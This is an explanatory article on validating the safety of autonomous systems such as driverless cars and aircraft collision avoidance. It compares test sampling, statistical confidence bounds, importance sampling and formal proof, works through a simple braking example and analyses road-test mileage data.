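# Sampling and formal proof in the validation of autonomous systems, and how to combine them

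## The safety claim and the two kinds of evidence for it

Validating an autonomous system means finding out, before people depend on it, whether it behaves safely in the conditions it will meet. These systems include driverless cars, aircraft collision avoidance systems, self-steering ships and robots that work near people. Engineers call them cyber-physical systems because software and a physical machine act on each other over time. Validation is hard because most of these systems already work well by the time anyone validates them, and the failures that remain are rare. A few thousand uneventful test drives provide very little evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million hours.

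Engineers can gather evidence that a system is safe in two broad ways. With sampling methods, they run the system many times, usually in simulation, and see how often it fails. With formal verification, they write a mathematical model of the system and prove that every behaviour of the model is safe. These methods produce different kinds of statement, so it helps to define exactly what a safety claim asserts before asking how to support it.

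### What counts as a failure, and how likely it is

The system under test is the autonomous system being assessed for safety, including its controller and any learned components. A run is one stretch of its operation, such as an approach to a junction or an encounter between two aircraft. What happens in a run depends on disturbances outside the designers' control, such as sensor noise, weather and other drivers. The sequence of disturbances in one run is denoted x. For most systems x is long, because new disturbances arrive at every time step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

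The specification states precisely what counts as safe behaviour, and so what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Engineers usually write such statements in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A computer can then check a recorded run and measure how near it came to a violation. A single recorded run can show a violation of a requirement that some bad event never happens, but not of a requirement that some good event eventually happens, because the good event might still occur after the recording ends.

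Given a specification, let f(x) be 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise. To say how likely failure is, one also needs a probability model of the conditions the system will meet in use. Work on rare failures, such as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), calls this the nominal distribution. Engineers build it from recorded data, from expert judgement, or from some mixture of the two. The failure probability is then

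p = E[f(x)],

the average of f over the nominal distribution. Since f takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is simply the chance that one run fails.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) use the same formula, under the name "residual risk", in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. The weather does not depend on what a driverless car does, but some people near the car will change their behaviour because of it, and may even try to defeat its safety measures. For that part of the environment, He and colleagues would assume the reasonable worst case instead of a measured frequency. Either way, p depends on both the system and its environment, so moving a car from Phoenix to Oslo changes p even if the software stays the same.

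### A braking system with one uncertain input

Real nominal distributions can have hundreds of dimensions, but a one-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand and can serve as a benchmark for every method.

For example, an automatic braking system might measure the gap to the car ahead with a sensor whose error X is the only uncertain input, standardised to follow the normal distribution N(0,1). A large positive error makes the gap look longer than it is, and if X ≥ 4 the car brakes too late and crashes. A large negative error makes the gap look shorter, and if X ≤ −3.6 the car brakes hard unnecessarily and the vehicle behind runs into it. The specification is that no collision occurs, so f(X) = 1 in those two tails and 0 between them.

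The normal distribution has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ above 4 and 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ below −3.6. The true failure probability is their sum, p = 1.91 × 10⁻⁴, or about one run in 5,240. Five out of six failures are rear-end collisions.

We assume that the engineer who has to validate the system does not know these numbers. She does not know where the thresholds are, or even that there are two. We use the true value only to check her answers.

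### Three claims that are easy to run together

She might want to establish any of three things.

| Claim | In symbols | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | f(x) = 1 for some x | One failing run | A proof that covers every x |
| No failure is possible | f(x) = 0 for every x | A proof that covers every x | One failing run |
| Failures are rarer than a threshold θ | E[f(x)] < θ | Enough sampled runs, up to a stated confidence, or a proof | Enough sampled runs, up to a stated confidence, or a proof |

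Suppose the engineer tries X = 4.3 and the car crashes. The crash disproves the claim that no failure is possible, however many later runs succeed. But she has learned almost nothing about the third claim, because a failing run shows that failing conditions exist but not how probable they are in total. Here p is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the same crash could have occurred if p were above or below that range.

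How she found the failing run matters when judging how common failures are. If 4.3 had turned up among her first hundred random draws from the nominal distribution, that would be a strong hint that failures are common, but it is no such hint if she picked 4.3 because she already suspected trouble with long errors.

Conversely, a proof that no failure is possible establishes the third claim for every threshold, since p is then zero, and it requires no nominal distribution. But a proof covers only the conditions written into it. In the braking system, some errors cause a crash, but none between −3.5 and 3.5 do. A proof of this restricted claim would not show how often the error falls outside that range, which is again a question about probability.

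Passing runs cannot establish the second claim when the inputs vary continuously, because untried values always remain between the tried ones. The runs can support a confidence bound, a limit computed from test data that lies above the true p with a stated frequency, such as 95%. A smaller threshold requires more ordinary runs.

Roughly, formal verification addresses the second claim and sampling the third. But formal methods can also compute or bound the probability that a system with random behaviour meets its specification, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes. The result is a theorem about p that has the nominal distribution as one of its premises.

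He and colleagues argue that the second claim is a poor target for driverless cars and household robots, because proofs over every scenario take too much computation and tend to be very conservative. To their knowledge, nobody has shown that a driverless car will never crash in real traffic. They would have developers prove that p lies below a threshold, and then keep lowering the threshold. This seems right for whole vehicles on public roads, but less clearly right for parts of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) starts from the narrower question of what formal methods are best suited to answer. It says they may give strong guarantees about selected components, while testing, simulation and monitoring in use cover the rest of the system.

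### Access to the system, and the search for failures

An engineer's access to a system's internals limits which claims she can try to establish. With white-box access, she has a description of the internals that she can reason about mathematically. Black-box access only lets her supply inputs and observe outputs, and gray-box access lies between the two. Full formal verification needs something like white-box access, because a proof has to be about a model. For sampling, she only needs to be able to run the system.

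Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and they put neural networks with millions of parameters in the second group. Commercial secrecy can also make a system a black box. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ship's subsystems may come from several suppliers who do not want to reveal their code. Access can be very limited. In a case described by the Stanford AI Lab, researchers could not read a simulator's state and could control it only through the seed of its random number generator, but they still found failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system.

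Those researchers were doing falsification, the search for any failing run. Estimating p requires sampling from the nominal distribution or correcting for departures from it, whereas falsification can choose x in any way that works, usually by minimising a cost function such as the closest distance between two vehicles. Sitorus and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to steer several other ships towards a vessel fitted with a collision-avoidance system, with a reward that discouraged abrupt turns so that the encounters stayed believable. This gives engineers collisions to study, but not a collision rate. If 300 out of 1,000 such runs ended in a collision, the 30% would measure the agent's skill at causing collisions at least as much as the ship's safety.

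A related task is to find the most likely failure. For the braking system, this is X = −3.6, where the normal density is about 4.6 times as high as at X = 4. Knowing this can help an engineer decide what to fix first, but this single point doesn't give p, the probability that X falls beyond either threshold.

Corso and colleagues let a system count as safe if no failure has turned up "after adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, or if the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The second criterion gives better grounds for calling a system safe, because other people can check a claim about the failure probability, while the first depends on what "adequate" means. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an unsolved problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

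### How the survey and the textbook divide the field

Corso and colleagues sort the black-box methods into four families. Optimization searches over whole sequences of disturbances. Path planning builds a sequence step by step and uses the state of the environment to reach unexplored situations. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state. These three are used to find failures or the most likely failure. The fourth, importance sampling, is used to estimate p when failures are rare. It draws runs from a distribution that makes failures more frequent, then reweights the results to correct for the change in distribution. They exclude formal verification from the survey.

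According to Penguin Random House, the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) begins with how to set up a validation problem, then covers sampling-based failure analysis (falsification and failure probability estimation), and ends with formal methods for reachability analysis, explainability and runtime monitoring. Reachability analysis determines which states a system can enter. Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, a course for computer science students, follows much the same order.

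This division is a sensible way to teach the algorithms, but anyone judging a safety case also needs to distinguish falsification from estimation within sampling. Both run the system repeatedly, but only estimation produces a number that can be compared with a target.

### Where the numerical targets come from

The best-known target is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. At that rate, a single aircraft in continuous flight would go about 114,000 years, on average, between occurrences of a given condition. The figure appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on how makers of large airliners can show that their systems are safe enough. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for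 hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. When the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde in the 1960s, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

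The FAA also says that the figure is not an accident-rate goal. Meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur, or if a single component failure could bring down the aircraft, however improbable that failure is. Catastrophic conditions normally require several failures together, and analysts often calculate very small probabilities by treating those failures as independent and multiplying their rates. This method is harder to apply when a controller makes a bad decision in an unusual situation with every part working, because the event does not divide so easily into independent failures.

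A footnote in the European Union's type-approval rules for driverless vehicles gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the figure comes from aggregate data on current road accidents. It therefore leaves out the performance of careful drivers and of the best available technology, both of which manufacturers are supposed to consider where data exist. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote.

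He and colleagues also cite a target of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. For driverless cars, they cite a target crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

Flight hours, operating hours, items and populations are different denominators, and p is measured per run. To compare p with a target, we need to know how often the tested situation arises. Suppose the braking system meets that situation once in 1,000 hours of driving, and one crash in ten kills one person. Then p = 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ gives about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. This is well below the European figure, although that figure has to cover everything the vehicle does, not only braking. If the situation arises every ten hours, the result is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, nineteen times the European figure.

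## Counting failures in ordinary test runs

The simplest way to estimate p is direct sampling, or Monte Carlo testing, which draws the conditions for every run from the nominal distribution. The engineer first fixes the claim, say that p is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, and the number of runs, n. She then draws n sets of conditions independently, runs the system in each, and checks every run against the specification. She computes an estimate of p and a confidence bound from the number of failures, k. The calculation doesn't depend on how many uncertain inputs a run has.

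### How many runs an estimate takes

The natural estimate of p is the fraction of runs that fail, k/n. A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For a rare event this distance means little until we compare it with p itself, so we divide by p:

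relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

The expected number of failures is np. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative error is about one over the square root of np. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are, and p only determines how long it takes to collect them.

For the braking system, where p is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴, getting the relative standard error down to 10% takes about 524,000 runs. Even then, roughly one estimate in three will be off by more than 10%. For an estimate to fall within 10% of the true value 95% of the time, the engineer needs about 384 failures, which takes about two million runs.

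The number of runs, n, must grow in proportion to 1/p. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that a tighter proof could not remove this requirement. If n grows more slowly than 1/p as failures become rarer, the estimate almost certainly misses by more than any percentage chosen in advance. This happens because most sets of n runs contain no failures, which makes the estimate zero.

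### Bounds from no failures, or a few

An estimate of zero is useless as a safety claim, but a clean record still supports an upper bound. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than δ would make the clean record a surprise, so the engineer rules them out. The bound is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

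For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln 20 is almost 3, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs support a claim that p is below 0.003. A claim that p is below 10⁻⁹ needs three billion clean runs. If each run takes one second to simulate, they would take 95 years on one processor, or five weeks on a thousand.

A plan that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. Suppose the engineer wants to show that p is below 10⁻³, and the braking system's true p is one fifth of that. She needs 2,995 clean runs, and there is a 44% chance that at least one of them fails. She can improve her chances of passing by planning a longer test that allows a few failures.

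| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show p < 10⁻³ at 95% confidence | Chance that the braking system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 56% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 77% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 88% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 94% |

These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning to any k. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs falls to δ:

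Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the formula reduces to the one for a clean record. If two of 10,000 braking runs fail, which is a typical result, the estimate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the 95% upper bound is 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. With 100 failures in 524,000 runs, the bound is only about 18% above the estimate.

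### Stopping when the result looks good

All of these bounds assume that the engineer fixed n beforehand. In practice, people watch the results and stop testing once the bound is low enough. Suppose an engineer does this when p is exactly 10⁻³, so the claim "p is below 10⁻³" is barely false. She looks after 2,995 runs and accepts the system if none has failed. Otherwise she continues to 4,742 runs and accepts it if only one has failed, and so on down the table. Each look alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system, but the four together have about an 11% chance, and if she is willing to continue forever, she is certain to pass it eventually.

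An anytime-valid interval avoids this problem because it holds at every sample size at once. Ray and Thakkar (2026) report in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that Howard and colleagues derived such intervals from non-negative supermartingales. These are running scores that never fall below zero and cannot grow on average if the hypothesis under test is true.

In a simple version, the engineer picks an alternative value of p before testing, say 2 × 10⁻⁴, and starts a score at 1. After each pass she multiplies the score by (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴)/(1 − 10⁻³), or about 1.0008. After each failure she multiplies it by 0.2, the ratio of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If p is really 10⁻³ or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check the score after every run and accept the system as soon as it reaches 20. With no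 failures this takes about 3,740 runs instead of 2,995, and each failure adds about 2,010 more. A bad choice of alternative means more runs but does not weaken the guarantee. To get a full interval, she keeps a score for every candidate value of p and discards the candidates whose score has reached 20.

### Miles on the road

Test driving is direct sampling in which real traffic supplies the nominal distribution. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of it a safety claim would need. They treated each mile as one run. The US had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula for a clean record gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to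 cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The last column of the table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, if it is in fact 20% safer.

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
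|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is more than every figure in the injury and crash rows and slightly less than the smallest figure for deaths.

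Over those miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure rests on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the exact 95% interval is only 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone does not explain the gap. The RAND figures are so large partly because they assume a 20% improvement, and a much safer fleet can show its advantage in far fewer miles.

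The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has independently checked the comparison on an earlier and smaller set of miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, which is 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

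The agreement is reassuring because the two analyses estimate the human crash rate very differently. Waymo puts it at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use uncorrected police reports from the whole urban area. A confidence interval computed from crash counts doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from these choices of method.

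Some comparisons in the same data are based on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people who could be injured. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

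Waymo's mileage up to 2024 is too low to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At the human rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

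At the same rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with at most one would show a lower rate with 95% confidence, while a fleet with two would narrowly miss that threshold. This comparison is therefore becoming feasible, at least for a fleet much safer than human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them as a separate category. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would still take over thirty times as many miles.

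The formulas assume that p stays the same across all runs. A software update changes the system under test, so strictly it resets n to zero. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, because each one alone would have much less data, and uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is ready. Its crash rates therefore describe an average over past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. They are good evidence about how well the company builds its cars, but they do not bound the failure probability of its latest release.

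If a software release drives 40 million miles before the next one replaces it, Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes over that distance, including about eight with a serious injury or death. Those counts are large enough to show clearly whether a release is no safer than human drivers. But human drivers would have less than one fatal crash, so each release would be replaced before there was enough evidence about deaths.

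### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation targets are far stricter than those for road vehicles. To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a developer would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli used this kind of arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that statistical methods cannot establish such low rates. They also considered two ways around the problem.

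Developers can try to reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate in two ways. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need excessive testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if one failure in a hundred is common to both, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, the joint rate is 10⁻⁷. To show that the joint rate is below 10⁻⁹, the developer has to test the pair for three billion hours, so adding a second version doesn't remove the need for the long test.

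Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian inference in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is only 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

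These arguments limit what testing can show by itself. They leave open how much it can add to other evidence.

### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example that they have verified a simple emergency-stop function. A Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over p, and when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

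Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence a that p is no greater than some ambitious engineering goal g. She wants to claim that p is below a looser threshold θ. After n clean miles, the worst possible prior has all of her belief in the goal sitting exactly at g and all of her doubt sitting just above θ, where a clean record is easiest to explain away. Her confidence in the claim is then at least

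a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues set the claimed bound θ to the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and the goal g to a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 275 million in the RAND analysis. The required mileage rises to about the RAND figure when prior confidence is about one half, and to 476 million when it is 10%.

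The method saves so many miles because the driving only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, which roughly doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. The rest of the confidence comes from a prior belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. Road testing could hardly have produced that belief, since a classical test of it at 90% confidence would take 21 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, or from verifying safety subsystems that are simple enough for conventional methods. With this prior, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than g, because the assessor has stated no grounds for one.

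In the braking system example, a wrong prior makes a false claim much more likely to pass. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is below 10⁻⁴, but p exceeds both bounds. The formula requires about 8,300 clean runs, which the system has a 21% chance of producing. The classical test requires almost 30,000, which the system has about a one in 300 chance of producing. The method is conservative in how it fills in the parts of the prior that the assessor left unspecified, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the parts she specified.

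A failure during testing can also greatly increase the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers this case but needs a lower limit on p, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one death, the worst prior is the one that places the belief that the goal is met at that limit, where a death is almost impossible. The requirement in the 90% case then rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million.

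Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim and statistical model. They cite results in which small departures from independence between runs changed the conclusions considerably. This matters for road data because consecutive miles share the same weather, street and traffic. The level of detail in the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor whose logs record that it failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Even cautious use of such logs could lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

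The same framework lets an assessor keep some of the evidence from before a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive through spring and summer. If the assessor believes that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones, the earlier miles can count towards the new claim, and she needs fewer new miles. For a software update, she would have to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. That is hard to defend for a learned controller, because retraining can improve its driving in most situations and make it worse in a few.

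## Making rare failures more frequent in simulation

In direct sampling, almost every run passes, and the engineer learns very little about p from a pass. In simulation, she doesn't have to wait for the nominal distribution to produce a dangerous disturbance. She can draw the runs from a different distribution (importance sampling), or keep the nominal distribution and restart the runs that have come closest to failing (multilevel splitting).

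### Importance sampling

Let π(x) be the probability density of run x under the nominal distribution. The engineer chooses a proposal distribution with density q(x), draws n runs from it and simulates them. She gives each run an importance weight,

w(x) = π(x)/q(x),

so a run that the proposal makes a thousand times more frequent counts for a thousandth as much. She then adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by n:

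estimate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average, because the proposal density cancels:

E_q[f(X) w(X)] = ∫ f(x) · (π(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

= ∫ f(x) π(x) dx = p.

The proof holds only if q(x) is positive for every failing run x with positive nominal density. If the proposal cannot produce some of these runs, the estimate leaves out their share of p.

For a one-sided version of the braking system, suppose that only X ≥ 4 is a failure, so that p = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The engineer shifts the sensor error from N(0,1) to N(4,1), which makes half of the runs fail. The weight is

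w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(−4x + 8).

Suppose her first five draws are 3.4, 4.2, 3.8, 5.1 and 4.6. The draws of 3.4 and 3.8 pass and count as zero. The other three have weights of 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.04 × 10⁻⁵, and their sum divided by five is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is close to the true value p only by luck, because the standard error after five runs is 95% of p.

To find how many runs she needs, we calculate the variance of a single weighted result relative to p²:

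E_q[f(X) w(X)²]/p² − 1 = e¹⁶ · P(Z ≥ 8)/p² − 1 ≈ 4.51,

where Z is a standard normal variable. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 451 runs. Direct sampling needs 3.16 million, about 7,000 times as many.

She doesn't know that the threshold is at 4, so she would be unlikely to choose this shift exactly. But other shifts also save a great deal:

| Distribution of the sensor error | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
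|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), direct sampling | 0.003% | 3,160,000 |
| N(2,1) | 2.3% | 5,270 |
| N(3,1) | 16% | 934 |
| N(4,1) | 50% | 451 |
| N(5,1) | 84% | 710 |
| N(6,1) | 98% | 3,175 |

The last row shows that raising the failure rate too far can make sampling less efficient. Nearly every run from N(6,1) fails, yet the estimate needs seven times as many runs as with N(4,1). Most of the failure probability lies just above 4, where N(6,1) produces few runs. Those runs have large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them are drawn.

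### The ideal proposal

The variance would be zero if f(x)w(x) had the same value for every run drawn. For this, q(x) must be proportional to f(x)π(x), and since f(x)π(x) integrates to p, the ideal proposal is

q*(x) = f(x)π(x)/p.

This is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly p, so one run would be enough to find p. For the one-sided braking system, it is the normal distribution restricted to values of at least 4.

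The engineer can't write this distribution down in advance, because its formula contains p, the number she is trying to find, and requires knowing which runs fail. Practical methods therefore start from a poor proposal and use the results of early runs to bring it closer to q*.

### The cross-entropy method

In the cross-entropy method, the engineer picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to q*. She measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to the proposal q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average of log q(x) over failing runs. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the best mean is the average of the failing runs, which is 4.23 in the one-sided example.

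To calculate that average she needs failing runs, and at first she has none. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, describe the usual solution, a series of easier failure definitions that approach the real one. In the braking example it would take three rounds:

1. Draw a batch from N(0,1) and keep the 10% of runs with the largest errors, which are those above about 1.28. Their average is 1.76, so the next proposal is N(1.76, 1).
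2. Draw from N(1.76, 1) and again keep the top 10%, now those above 3.04. Their weighted average is 3.32.
3. Draw from N(3.32, 1). A quarter of these runs exceed 4, so the real definition of failure can now take over. Their weighted average is 4.23.

The averages in the second and third rounds need importance weights because those runs no longer come from the nominal distribution. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 450 runs with N(4.23, 1) as the final proposal.

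Engineers have modified this procedure in several ways. A mixture of several normal distributions can cover separate groups of failures, although *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several such groups. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), an adaptive mixture gave accurate estimates of probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, and its advantage over two other adaptive methods grew as failures became rarer. If each simulation takes a lot of computation, the engineer can fit a faster approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, and use it to guess where the failures are, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). She uses the surrogate only to choose the proposal and still runs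 the real simulator to decide which runs fail. An inaccurate surrogate therefore means she needs more runs, but it doesn't bias the estimate, provided the proposal can still produce every kind of failure.

She can also draw a fixed share of the runs from the nominal distribution, as in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. If that share is 10%, q(x) is at least a tenth of π(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10.

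### Long runs with many disturbances

Importance sampling becomes much harder when a run has hundreds of random inputs, because small errors in fitting the proposal can compound and remove almost the whole gain. Suppose the braking simulation has 200 further inputs that have no effect on the crash, and the engineer's fitting procedure wrongly shifts each of them by 0.2 standard deviations. Each shift multiplies the average squared weight by exp(0.2²), so all 200 multiply it by e⁸, or about 3,000. The number of runs needed rises from 451 to 1.6 million, about half of what direct sampling needs.

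One remedy is to choose each disturbance using the system's current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a small neural network that takes the state and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The network learns how this distribution depends on the state, rather than learning a separate distribution for every time step. The importance weight of a run is the product of the density ratios at each step.

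The training procedure kept a set of runs and repeatedly drew candidate replacements from the current proposal distribution. It accepted each replacement with a probability that depended on the ratio of the two runs' weights, then refitted the network to the updated set. This moves the set towards q* without requiring p, because p cancels in the ratio. The procedure also gave partial credit to near misses, because nearly all the early runs pass and would otherwise have provided no guidance.

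The method was tested on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs on each system. The last three columns of the table give the average absolute error as a percentage of p.

| System | p | Disturbance values per run | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
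| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Ten trials allow only a rough comparison. A trial of 50,000 direct runs on the F-16 should produce about three failures and an average error of about 44%, so the 74% in the table is partly bad luck. A fairer measure of the gain is how many direct runs would match the new method's accuracy. The F-16 would need about 1.2 million, or 24 times as many, and the factors are about 180 for the pendulum and 18 for aircraft collision avoidance. These factors already account for the runs used to find the proposal, which are included in the new method's 50,000.

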